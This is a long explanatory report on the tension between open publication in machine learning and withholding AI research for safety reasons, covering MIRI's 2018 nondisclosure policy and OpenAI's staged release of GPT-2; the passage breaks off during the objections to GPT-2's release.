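# Open Science and the Withholding of AI Research on Safety Grounds

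## Why machine learning publishes openly and why some safety researchers do not

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs by training them on data instead of writing out their rules. This report uses "academic ML" for the people who publish at its conferences, whether they work at universities or companies. They expect one another to make their papers free to read, and ideally to release the code, the data and the model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They judge a piece of work largely by what others can check and reuse.

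The AI safety community consists of the researchers, organisations and funders whose main aim is to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Many publish in the same venues as other machine learning researchers and share their habits. But a good number think that some results help people misuse AI, or speed up the development of dangerous systems before anyone knows how to control them, and that whoever finds such a result should withhold part or all of it. Researchers used to open publication can feel they are being asked to believe claims that nobody is allowed to check. Since 2018, the expectations of openness and withholding have conflicted over individual papers, whole models and legislation.

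### How free publication became the rule

The habit of posting papers online before peer review came to machine learning from physics. In 1991 the physicist Paul Ginsparg started arXiv, an online archive for these papers, which are called preprints. Computer scientists got their own section in 1998, but for about ten years they mostly used their personal home pages instead. Sutton and Gong (2017) matched 82,427 papers from 63 selective computer science conferences against the archive and found that the share with a copy on arXiv rose from 1% to 23% in a decade. In machine learning it passed 60%. At ICML, one of the field's main conferences, 278 of the 427 papers accepted in 2017 had an arXiv copy, and 204 of those were posted before the reviewers' decision. The matching required identical titles, so the true figures are probably a little higher.

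Machine learning researchers publish openly largely for speed. Selective conferences in computer science typically accept between 10% and 30% of submissions, and researchers whose paper is rejected wait months for the next deadline. A preprint lets people read the paper in the meantime. Sutton and Gong describe cases in which follow-up work appeared in the same conference session as the paper it built on.

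Career concerns also help explain why researchers publish openly. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Else Does It*, interviewed 15 academics in AI and human-computer interaction, nine of whom described preprinting as a norm of their community. One had picked up the practice from her adviser without ever discussing it. The interviewees also wanted to be noticed among so many papers, feared that a rival would publish first, and were concerned about jobs and annual reviews. The sample is small, but these motives matter because a researcher who withholds a paper, for whatever reason, gives up citations and a claim to priority.

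Posting is also close to irreversible, so an author who regrets sharing a dangerous result cannot take it back. Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* that authors grant arXiv a perpetual and irrevocable licence, and that the archive adds new versions of a paper instead of deleting old ones. For roughly nine in ten submissions, arXiv also distributes the source files, including comments the authors forgot to remove.

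*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and that it limited how much each person may submit from 1 October. *Research paper overload* (Lemire, 2026) gives the cap as two papers a month. Boboris justifies the limit by the load on moderators in a time of AI-assisted writing and does not give dangerous content as a reason.

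Free access to papers was also a political cause in machine learning. In 2001 the editorial board of *Machine Learning*, a subscription journal, resigned and founded the free *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. When the publisher Springer Nature announced another subscription journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University coordinated a petition against it, which went online on a Saturday in April 2018. By Tuesday morning, 2,160 people had promised not to submit to the journal, review for it or edit it, according to Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018). Price (2018), in *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal*, cited a report in the magazine *Science* that the number had reached about 3,000 by 15 May. The signatories objected to journals that charge authors as well as to those that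 charge readers. The publisher replied that a selective journal costs money and that spreading the cost over many readers is fairer than charging a few authors, and it went ahead with the launch in January 2019.

That quarrel was about who pays for papers, and nobody in it proposed to keep a result secret. Dietterich spoke of a community that had embraced openness in papers, software and data sets, but he did not mention weights. Sharing weights became more important as training grew more expensive. When Google put the weights of its language model BERT online in late 2018, groups that could never have trained such a model could adapt it to their own tasks.

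### What openness is for

Dietterich's own argument was mainly about access, since some universities cannot afford subscriptions and some authors cannot afford publication fees. Sutton and Gong similarly argue that preprints let smaller groups and researchers in poorer countries read the newest work immediately and circulate their own just as fast.

Readers need a paper's code and data to rerun its experiments and find any mistakes. Otherwise, they must trust the reported numbers. Sharing the code and data also saves the next group months of rebuilding them.

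Accountability is another reason to publish, and it matters more as companies do more of the research. If outsiders cannot examine a system, they have to take its maker's word for what it can do and how safe it is. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, warn that less openness could give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over AI. They also note that labs may be tempted to use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping their advances to themselves.

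Machine learning researchers have always followed the norm of open publication loosely. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that few researchers or labs always publish a system that others can run, and many papers come without the models, data and code needed for a straightforward replication. The usual reasons are practical or commercial. Safety researchers who withhold code are therefore doing something already common in the field, but safety is a new reason for doing it.

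### What a developer can release or hold back

Arguments about "openness" often go wrong because the two sides have different objects in mind. At least seven are in play.

| Item | What it gives the recipient |
|---|---|
| The idea | A direction to search in, or just the knowledge that something works |
| The paper | A description of method and results, enough to attempt a rebuild |
| The code | A much shorter route to a rebuild, for those with the data and computing power |
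| The data | Material for training another model, and for examining what the original learned from |
| The weights | The finished model, to run and modify at will, beyond the developer's recall |
| Access to a running model | The model's answers, on terms the developer can change or end |
| Evidence about risk | Grounds for judging the developer's safety claims, and sometimes a guide to weak spots |

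Developers do not always release a model's weights, data and training code together. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, even if its data and training code stay private. Under structured access, people use or study a model through a controlled service without ever holding the weights.

Whittlestone and Ovadya add that developers choose when to release their work and to whom, as well as what to release. In a staged release, a developer publishes progressively larger or more capable versions, pausing between them to study the effects. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2. In selective disclosure, a developer publishes only some results or details, or shares them only with chosen people, and keeps the rest private.

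### True information that does harm

Safety researchers who argue against publishing often use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "information hazard", which many people shorten to "infohazard". In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He catalogues ways in which knowledge can do harm, but does not try to establish how common they are or how they compare with the benefits.

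A few entries in the catalogue matter for AI. A *data hazard* lies in specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The weights of a dangerous model would also be a data hazard. An *idea hazard* is a general idea that is dangerous even without the specifics. Once a competent team knows that fission can power a bomb, it can work out the details, and sometimes it helps enough just to show that something is possible. A researcher can publish a paper and withhold the files if the hazard is in the data, but this doesn't work for an idea hazard, because even the abstract reveals the idea.

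Even published facts can carry an *attention hazard*. Somebody who wants to do damage has countless options, and a careful public discussion of society's worst vulnerabilities helps him narrow them down. Bostrom notes that clumsy secrecy has the same effect, because an adversary may infer that whatever people are hiding is valuable. A safety researcher who announces that a result is too dangerous to publish therefore also draws attention to it.

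Bostrom also sorts hazards by their effects. In an *enemy hazard*, information strengthens an adversary. In a *development hazard*, progress in a field increases what people in general can do, with some terrible results, whether or not there is a particular adversary. His example is the basic physics done in the decades before 1945, mostly by people who had no weapon in mind.

All of these entries concern harm to third parties, but others concern harm to the person who learns the fact. Bostrom imagines a dying mother whose son has been killed in a distant war. If the letter with the news is delayed, she dies in peace; if it arrives, she spends her last days in despair. He calls this a psychological reaction hazard and lists spoilers for films and football matches nearby. A warning label can prevent much of this harm because people can decline to read what would upset them, but it doesn't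 protect third parties from a willing reader. The disputes over AI research are almost entirely about harm to others, so calling research an "infohazard" in that setting doesn't imply that its readers are too delicate for it.

Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it did not exist, because society may still invest too little in finding and sharing knowledge. When the danger comes from partial information, publishing more may remove it. He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote on secrecy in national security, as saying that insiders whose power rests on access to secrets will naturally see publication as a threat. He also identifies a *norm hazard* in withholding, because every convenient exception weakens the habit of truthful reporting, which may be worth more than the benefit of any one exception. He leaves open whether society should steer research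 away from dangerous knowledge or keep inquiry free and accept the losses.

### Faster progress and closer races

Some safety researchers worry that publishing will speed up AI development as well as help bad actors. AI systems could become very capable before anyone can make them reliably do what their designers intend. A paper that improves these systems leaves less time for safety work, even if nobody misuses it. Safety papers can have the same effect, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Researchers use the term "capabilities spillover" for the extent to which safety research also makes AI more powerful or speeds its development.

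Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) was the fullest early treatment of the subject. He used "openness" to mean, unless he specified otherwise, releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already did a good deal of this, partly because talented young researchers prefer employers who let them build a reputation.

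Bostrom judges openness favourably in the short run. One person can use code or an algorithm without leaving less for others, so giving them away spreads existing techniques at little cost. The gain is small only because so much is already public. Over the medium run, a law or custom that forced every firm to publish might cut the profits that pay for research. A single lab that chose to be more open would reduce its rivals' incentives less, and Bostrom thinks its choice would plausibly speed progress. He expects faster progress to do more good than harm over these horizons, despite military uses, surveillance and lost jobs.

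He judges the long run differently, by two other problems: how to make extremely advanced AI do what its designers intend, and how to ensure that whoever controls it serves the common good. He gives little weight to openness speeding up AI, but worries that it brings competitors level. Suppose the leading developer has a working system and needs six more months to build and test its controls. If rivals have the same algorithms, stopping for six months hands the lead to somebody less careful. Or suppose the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. A developer far ahead could accept that for a while, but not one with ten close competitors. Having more competitors also makes it likelier that at least one goes ahead without safeguards.

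But Bostrom also sees benefits in openness. It reduces the chance that a small group captures the gains from advanced AI, which OpenAI gave as one of its reasons for existing when it started. It also lets outsiders work on safety. He suspects their help matters more for safety than for performance, because developers get plenty of objective feedback on whether a system works but much less on whether it is safe.

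His conclusions differ by what is being opened:

- Openness about safety techniques is good, so long as it does not spill over too much into other kinds.
- Openness about an organisation's goals and governance is generally welcome.
- Openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may heat up the race.
- Openness about science and code may be harmless while advanced AI is far off and costly once it is near.

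A lab could therefore be open at first and stop sharing its work later. But then, as Bostrom points out, its early openness does not credibly commit it to sharing the final product.

Bostrom argues for the direction of the effect but does not estimate how far one paper narrows the gap between a leader and its pursuers. He also assumes that a leader with time to spare might spend it on safety. Both the size of the effect and this assumption are open to doubt. The argument also depends heavily on the clause about spillover, which is where alignment researchers (those who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) find it hardest to say whether a result is safe to share. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, recorded disagreement about secrecy both inside and outside the AI safety community, with many people afraid of concentrating the power to build such systems in a few hands.

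### Which beliefs divide the two sides

The call for caution reached a wider audience in February 2018, when Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals, states and terrorists might exploit AI. Their proposals included exploring risk assessment before publication in areas of special concern, and arrangements for sharing some work only with trusted parties. They offered these as questions for research and did not propose a rule.

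A year later Whittlestone and Ovadya tried to explain why such proposals split the field. They found the same conflict in the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI, which calls for AI research to stay open to all but also for developers to restrict publication when misuse would endanger public health or safety. They grant that some people value openness for its own sake and will reject any restriction, but they suspect that most of the disagreement comes from three kinds of belief about facts that people could in principle investigate.

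Misuse of AI could be catastrophic, and so could control of the technology by a handful of firms. One disagreement is about which danger is larger.

People who agree entirely about the danger of a piece of research can still disagree about whether withholding it would help. If another group will build and release the same thing within months, withholding it hinders science and protects nobody, unless those months are enough to prepare defences. Computer security uses this kind of delay, with the finder of a flaw giving the software's maker time to fix it before disclosing it publicly. Later disputes over open-weight models would centre on a closely related question, marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools.

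Beliefs about future needs are the easiest source of disagreement to overlook. Someone who expects far more dangerous systems soon may want the field to practise restraint now, on models that are themselves fairly harmless, while others who think such systems are decades off will see only the drawbacks. They can argue at length about whether a particular model is dangerous without discussing their real disagreement, which is about how soon far more dangerous systems will arrive.

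Whittlestone and Ovadya offered this as a hypothesis and did not survey anyone, but it explains why evidence about one model so rarely settles an argument about publication. They wanted AI researchers to experiment with institutions like those in biology, where specialist organisations sort microorganisms by risk, and computer security, where established bodies manage the disclosure of flaws. They conceded that much AI research produces general capabilities whose uses no reviewer can easily foresee. In the meantime, whoever had a result decided whether to withhold it, even if they had a commercial reason to do so.

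## MIRI's decision in 2018 to keep its research private

Nine months after *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* proposed exploring risk assessment before publication, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, California, stopped publishing most of its work. Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, since he assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, he came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", mathematical work on how an idealised reasoner should think and decide.

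MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2018), announced the change in *2018 Update* on 22 November 2018, calling the new policy "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most results private unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. This reversed the academic practice of publishing unless there is a reason not to.

According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI was the first group to stop openly publishing all of its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios the step was useful "if only so that it generates data for the community" about its consequences.

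### The reasons MIRI gave

Soares called MIRI's work "deconfusion", meaning work that makes it possible to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. He compared the state of alignment to a child's ideas about infinity, because researchers did not yet have coherent concepts of "optimisation" or of what it would mean to aim a powerful system at a task. MIRI wanted to supply these concepts before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In 2017 it had started new lines of research to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that developers use to train nearly all modern models. The staff wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell, but Soares gave no technical details.

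One of MIRI's reasons for keeping its research private was capabilities spillover, which Soares explained with two analogies. Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, so the user knows how large the error can be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and if MIRI's insights were like this, it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the machine learning methods that can. Publishing insights of that kind might speed up the development of the systems MIRI feared. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind of insight one had, and that finding out might take years, so any such insight was a possible idea hazard in Bostrom's terms.

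Soares admitted that the worry matters less if AGI is close, since new theory would have little time to influence how anyone builds it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about when AGI would arrive, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

Soares's most unusual reason was that worrying about the consequences of their ideas could inhibit the researchers' thinking. They knew that an alignment idea might also help capabilities, and many of them, including Soares, noticed that they flinched away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. MIRI tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside without a long and irritating process. Researchers reported that they thought more freely there and that their brainstorming ranged more widely. Under the new policy, they could tell a colleague an idea first and consider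 its safety only when someone proposed to make it public.

The evidence for this is thin, consisting of reports from people who knew what the closed rooms were for. Retreats can also help for other reasons, and MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) attributed much of the energy of small research retreats to their novelty and limited length. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it applies to anyone who takes information hazards seriously. Researchers who must publish everything have a motive to avoid thinking of ideas they would consider dangerous.

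The remaining reasons had little to do with danger. MIRI was in a hurry, and writing papers takes time. Soares compared its current work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, hundreds of pages of correct intuitions about electromagnetism that most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations. People who read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had done the work, so he doubted they were learning much from them. He also mentioned that some startup founders find it easier to concentrate when nobody is watching, though he counted this as a minor benefit. Other groups were already doing outreach. MIRI could not take back a publication, but if it kept a result private, it could still publish later or show the result only to groups it trusted.

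Half of these reasons would have applied equally to harmless work, so an outsider should be careful about inferring from the policy that MIRI had found something dangerous.

Soares also listed drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, would get less feedback from scientists elsewhere, and would give donors less information for judging its work. Outside researchers would progress more slowly without its insights, and secrecy would bring social friction and paperwork. He promised to work on the recruiting problem, was not much worried about slowing down outsiders, and expected MIRI to bear the other drawbacks more or less in full. He thought it could do so because money was less scarce than it had been.

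### What became of the private work

In the announcement, Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the new research to die out soon, and that some of them hoped it would eventually make progress possible on every basic problem of alignment. The following May, MIRI wrote in *2018 in Review* (2019) that research had "continued apace". In December 2019, it reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results.

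A year later Soares judged that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was flawed. They had also been moving too slowly for a field that they believed had a deadline. Some staff left, others tried to rescue the research, and several, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory behind it.

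MIRI added that most of its other research was also private by default. It still published some work in those years. Scott Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames* offered a new way to model an agent and its surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where every hypothesis the reasoner can consider may be false. But MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of the whole, so readers could not use it to estimate the quality of the rest.

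Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since most ambitious research fails and MIRI had described this work as speculative from the start. But secrecy did limit what others could learn from the failure. Soares revealed the general aim, which was to find a workable basis for alignable AI that did not go through gradient descent. His account of the failure does not explain what MIRI tried or where it broke down, which another group interested in the same aim would need to know.

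Some drawbacks of secrecy were smaller than predicted. MIRI's spending rose from about $3.75 million in 2018 to slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. That year it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and about $1.1 million from others. MIRI (2024) reported that it had run no formal fundraiser since 2019, partly because of this support. Secrecy did not cut MIRI off from large donors, at least when they already knew the people involved.

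After two years of looking for a better plan, MIRI began putting policy and communications ahead of research in 2023. Its leaders had become more doubtful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the release of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to listen to warnings about extinction. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) stated the objective as persuading the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide. By mid-2026, *Announcing* (MIRI, 2026) listed long interviews, television clips and six new papers by MIRI's technical governance team.

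This was close to a reversal, because Soares had said in 2018 that MIRI's comparative advantage no longer lay in outreach. MIRI attributed the change to outside events and did not say that secrecy had been a mistake. It did promise to expand its research team to communicate better about its results.

### Judging work that outsiders cannot read

The most careful criticism came from a reviewer who had published an annual assessment of AI safety organisations since 2016 to advise donors. The reviewer compared what each organisation produced with what it spent, a method that does not work when an organisation keeps its research private.

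In the 2019 edition, the reviewer agreed that researchers should not disclose dangerous work early just to attract funding, and that if somebody has to do secret research to prevent a catastrophe, it was not clear who would be much better suited than MIRI. But the reviewer did not think donors could fund a group merely because it said it was doing good. It might publish nothing because it had found nothing publishable, because its members enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets, or because they were doing something bad. MIRI's researchers were evidently intelligent, which suggested that they at least believed in their work, but clever teams have spent years on pointless projects. Donors could rely on trust if they knew the researchers' moral code and had confidence in it, but the reviewer did not have that confidence in MIRI or in many other organisations.

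The review also touched on uncorrected errors. Two academic philosophers had criticised MIRI's published decision theory that year. The reviewer thought their main objections failed, but was convinced by their narrower point that MIRI's researchers had misunderstood the academic work they were attacking. Secrecy had probably worsened MIRI's isolation from academic philosophy. MIRI asked the reviewer to mention that *The Journal of Philosophy* had recently accepted one of its papers on decision theory. That is a fair answer for the work MIRI had published, but it doesn't address the private research, which no philosopher could read.

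Secrecy can also deter newcomers, because a field that hides its best work looks unproductive from outside and gives students who might have joined it little to learn from. Buck Shlegeris, who interviewed engineers for MIRI, held a public question-and-answer session, *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, in which he had to describe his undisclosed work in terms as general as "thinking about various kinds of math" and implementing things.

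The reviewer complained both that MIRI might have no good research and that it was hiding the field's best. One defender of MIRI found this funny, but the complaints are compatible because an outsider doesn't know which is true. Donors waste their money if MIRI has no good research, and the field is worse off if MIRI is hiding good work.

The same defender argued more convincingly that outsiders had hardly checked MIRI's work when it was public. Most of academia and industry took no interest, and the few researchers who did engage mostly said they could not see why the approach would succeed. If so, the policy removed very little scrutiny. But the little scrutiny there was had influenced a large funder. An evaluator at Open Philanthropy had read the published agent-foundations work and put the chance that it would prove very helpful at about 10%. As participants in the discussion remembered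 it, Open Philanthropy had thought poorly of MIRI's research but changed its mind and made a substantial grant after MIRI published a paper on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved.

A researcher whom MIRI funded suggested a compromise in which donors could fairly judge an organisation by its public output alone, but would not disqualify it for doing private work, just as they should not disqualify a charity for having overheads. Donors could divide the published output by the whole budget and see whether it was still good value. This works for donors who value the published papers, but not for those mainly interested in the private project, which was MIRI's largest focus in those years.

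### How much an assurance is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes the donor's difficulty more precise. How strongly evidence supports a claim depends on how much more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a secretive research group has good results. The group then announces that it has promising unpublished results. A group that really had them would say so 95% of the time. A group without them would say so 80% of the time, usually in good faith, since researchers tend to believe in their own projects. The outsider's new estimate is

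(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.19 / 0.83 ≈ 23%.

The announcement moved the estimate by three percentage points. The table compares the announcement with two other kinds of evidence. All the numbers are illustrative.

| What the outsider learns | Chance of this if the group has good results | Chance of this if it does not | Estimate afterwards (from 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group says it has promising unpublished results | 95% | 80% | 23% |
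| The group publishes a result that survives outside checking | 60% | 5% | 75% |
| The group says its main project has largely failed | 2% | 20% | about 2% |

Repeating the announcement adds almost no evidence, because a group that makes it in one annual report will nearly always make it in the next, whatever it has found. Three independent statements of this strength would raise the estimate to about 30%.

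The reviewer gave little weight even to MIRI's admission that 2019 had gone slowly, arguing that organisations differ mostly in how much they sound like salesmen. This seems too strict, because a group that depends on donations has little reason to exaggerate its disappointments. An unfavourable report is therefore more informative than a favourable one, as the last row of the table shows. One of MIRI's defenders said that a cheerful report from Soares would have been more worrying.

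A donor who knows the researchers well might set the 80% figure much lower, and would then learn more from their assurances. Newcomers can't do this, which is one way that secrecy favours insiders. A group can also let a trusted expert read the work in confidence and report a judgement, much as AI companies have since let outside evaluators review evidence about risk.

### Secrets between colleagues

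The argument about thinking freely assumed that people inside MIRI would talk openly to one another. But Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, described secrecy between colleagues in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, was a closely connected organisation that ran workshops on reasoning.) She recalled that as MIRI's leaders came to expect AGI sooner, many of her colleagues moved to secret projects about which she learned almost nothing. She said MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, since an honest answer might reveal that a secret project existed. Instead, they were to describe their work to an executive, who could connect people with similar interests. She also said that people discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive, on the theory that discussing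 the question seriously would bring it closer.

Taylor left before MIRI announced its policy, so her account can't show how the policy worked after 2018. But it shows that secrecy towards the public can lead to secrecy within an organization. If researchers have to ask an executive who might help with a half-formed idea, they lose much of the freedom Soares hoped for.

Readers disagreed about whether such a rule was foolish. One argued that people who understand the dangers of AGI are the ones who should be able to talk without permission. Another answered that armies, intelligence agencies and computer security teams all restrict information to those who need it, because even a trustworthy person has a small chance of slipping up, and the risk grows with each person who knows. A third pointed out that by the time a group knows it has a dangerous secret, it may be too late to start making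 rules. These reasons for restricting information are good when the work divides into separate tasks, but weaker for a small team trying to clarify its own basic concepts, where nobody knows in advance whose half-formed idea will matter. The alignment company Conjecture later tried to manage the problem with written rules about who could know what.

The larger dispute was over the cause of a severe mental health crisis that Taylor went through in 2017, which she connected with the atmosphere around MIRI. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that the crises she described had more to do with a separate social circle that drew people from the same network, and that MIRI had been right to be concerned about her. Taylor responded in a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), and noted that her first post's score had fallen from more than 200 points to 61 since his comment,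 which stood at 382. Readers' votes show which explanation of the illness they preferred, but are not evidence about the rule against asking colleagues. Taylor did not regret working at MIRI, where she thought she had done some of her best research.

### Does secrecy weaken the people who use it?

Arthur Kantrowitz, whose remark about insiders and their secrets Bostrom quoted, made a more general case against secrecy at the end of the Cold War. He took the title of *The Weapon of Openness* (Kantrowitz, 1989) from the physicist Niels Bohr, who had said that the best weapon of a dictatorship is secrecy and that a democracy's should be openness. Kantrowitz used "openness" to mean public access to the information needed for public decisions. He accepted that openness helps adversaries, but argued that a society gains more from it than it gives away.

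He argues mainly that secrecy makes it harder for groups to correct their mistakes. He distinguishes ordinary errors, which people can fix without embarrassing anybody important, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to keep for reasons of prestige, politics or money. In open science, critics attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals. Inside a secret project, someone who spots one can't call in outside experts, and the dispute becomes a political fight that the stronger side wins. This does most harm to projects that attempt a large leap, because they need to change course several times. Secrecy also hides waste and favouritism, and these habits pass from one project to the next.

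Kantrowitz thought secret wartime research succeeded because people trained in open institutions brought their habits with them, and the emergency kept them honest for a while. He thought the decay set in later. *The Weapon of Openness* gives few examples. In one, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking service, objected to a handful of mathematicians doing open research on cryptography, fearing that it would alert other countries to weaknesses in their own codes. Kantrowitz took this as an admission that even a small open effort finds things that large secret ones miss.

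Secrecy can also damage public trust. According to *Security Classification of Information*, a study of American government secrecy, unnecessary secrecy about fallout from nuclear tests in the 1950s and 1960s was probably a major reason the Atomic Energy Commission lost credibility with the public.

Critics of Kantrowitz reply that many secretive organisations perform well for decades. The NSA probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, an important method of breaking ciphers, years before academics published it. Nuclear physicists may have given the Manhattan Project a decisive lead by keeping their early results secret. Private companies develop most of their products in secret without obvious decline. American defence research didn't look dramatically worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s, despite thirty more years of secrecy. The critics accept that secrecy does harm but doubt that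 the harm keeps growing. If it doesn't, a group can reasonably keep its work secret for as long as the benefits outweigh the harm. The history can't really settle this, because budgets and much else changed over the same decades.

The comparison is too favorable to MIRI, however, because it lacked the tests that a code-breaking agency and a company have. The agency finds out whether it has broken the code, and the company finds out whether anyone buys the product. Soares wrote in 2018 that the case for MIRI's progress rested for the moment on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what its new understanding could do. A group in that position depends more than most on critics who don't share its assumptions, and keeping its research private made it harder for them to assess the work.

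MIRI's leaders, however, did not behave as the theory of cherished errors predicts. The new directions grew out of Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein's own ideas, yet after nearly four years Soares and Yudkowsky gave up on them as their main effort and said so publicly. Without seeing the work, it is impossible to know whether outside critics would have persuaded them to do so sooner.

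## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, less than three months after MIRI said it would keep its research private. The San Francisco lab, then still a nonprofit, kept less secret than MIRI did. It published a paper about the model but withheld the finished model. GPT-2 is a language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text, and it could continue a few opening lines for a page or more. In the best-known sample, it extended a news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and added a plausible biologist, Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz.

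The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained on 8 million web pages. OpenAI acknowledged that it had picked good samples to show. The model produced reasonable text in about half of its attempts on subjects that the training data covered well, such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical subjects.

### What OpenAI withheld, and why

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, and automate spam. It admitted that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped that withholding the larger models would limit how many groups did so at first and give the field time for a discussion. It called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right.

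| 2019 | Largest public model | Other material released | Still withheld from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million parameters, 8% of full size | Paper, code for generating text | Three larger models, training code, training data |
| May | 345 million | Samples of the models' output, part of the training data | Two larger models, which OpenAI offered to selected partners |
| August | 774 million | Technical report, a model contract for sharing with partners | The full model |
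| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text | No model |

(OpenAI later gave slightly higher counts for the smaller models, so the first also appears as 124 million.)

The name "staged release" dates only from May, when, according to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI revised its stance. In February it had not promised to release any more models, only to discuss its strategy publicly in six months. Its early critics were therefore attacking what looked like a permanent refusal.

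*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, reconstructs how OpenAI reached the decision. During 2018, colleagues who tried the model said things like "don't release this before the midterms", meaning the American elections that November. A senior employee told Shevlane that withholding it was also "a symbolic thing". The employee said that if researchers did not start changing their publication habits while the idea still seemed like a joke, they would not be ready in five years, when it mattered. OpenAI was also in a hurry to warn of the dangers before someone else released such a model in the usual way. In January 2019, Google researchers had described a related system and listed the generation of long, realistic articles among its exciting uses.

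OpenAI wanted to delay misuse of GPT-2 and to practice for more dangerous models. In the dispute that followed, its critics mostly discussed the first aim, while its defenders mostly discussed the second.

### The objections

In a discussion that VentureBeat reported, Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, said that withholding GPT-2 would do little against malicious users because the published ideas already made the model easy to reproduce. She said the policy would hurt students and academics in marginalised communities, who had the least access to computing power. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results within a month or two.

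The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI should have withheld the model but objected to how it had done so. It said OpenAI had published a list of general risks without rigorously assessing them. OpenAI had also let a few journalists, but not academics, try the full model, and headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed. Researchers who might have corrected these stories or looked for defences had nothing to examine. EFF also worried about the precedent, because private labs already had commercial reasons to keep data and code secret, and a culture of openness was one of the few pressures on them to publish. EFF asked OpenAI to give academics full access at the very least.

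François Chollet, who created the popular machine learning library Keras, was among those who called the staged release a publicity stunt. Shevlane explains that this suspicion spread easily because a lab that calls its model dangerous is also claiming that the model can do something new, which sounds like boasting in a field that competes for credit. One researcher joked that GPT-2 had improved on the previous record by 0.8 points of perplexity, a measure of a model's uncertainty about the next word, and concluded, "So it's dangerous now." That figure was accurate for one test, made of Wikipedia articles, where perplexity fell from 18.3 to 17.48. On a test that requires following a long passage to guess a word, which is more relevant to writing fake articles, it fell from 99 to 8.6.

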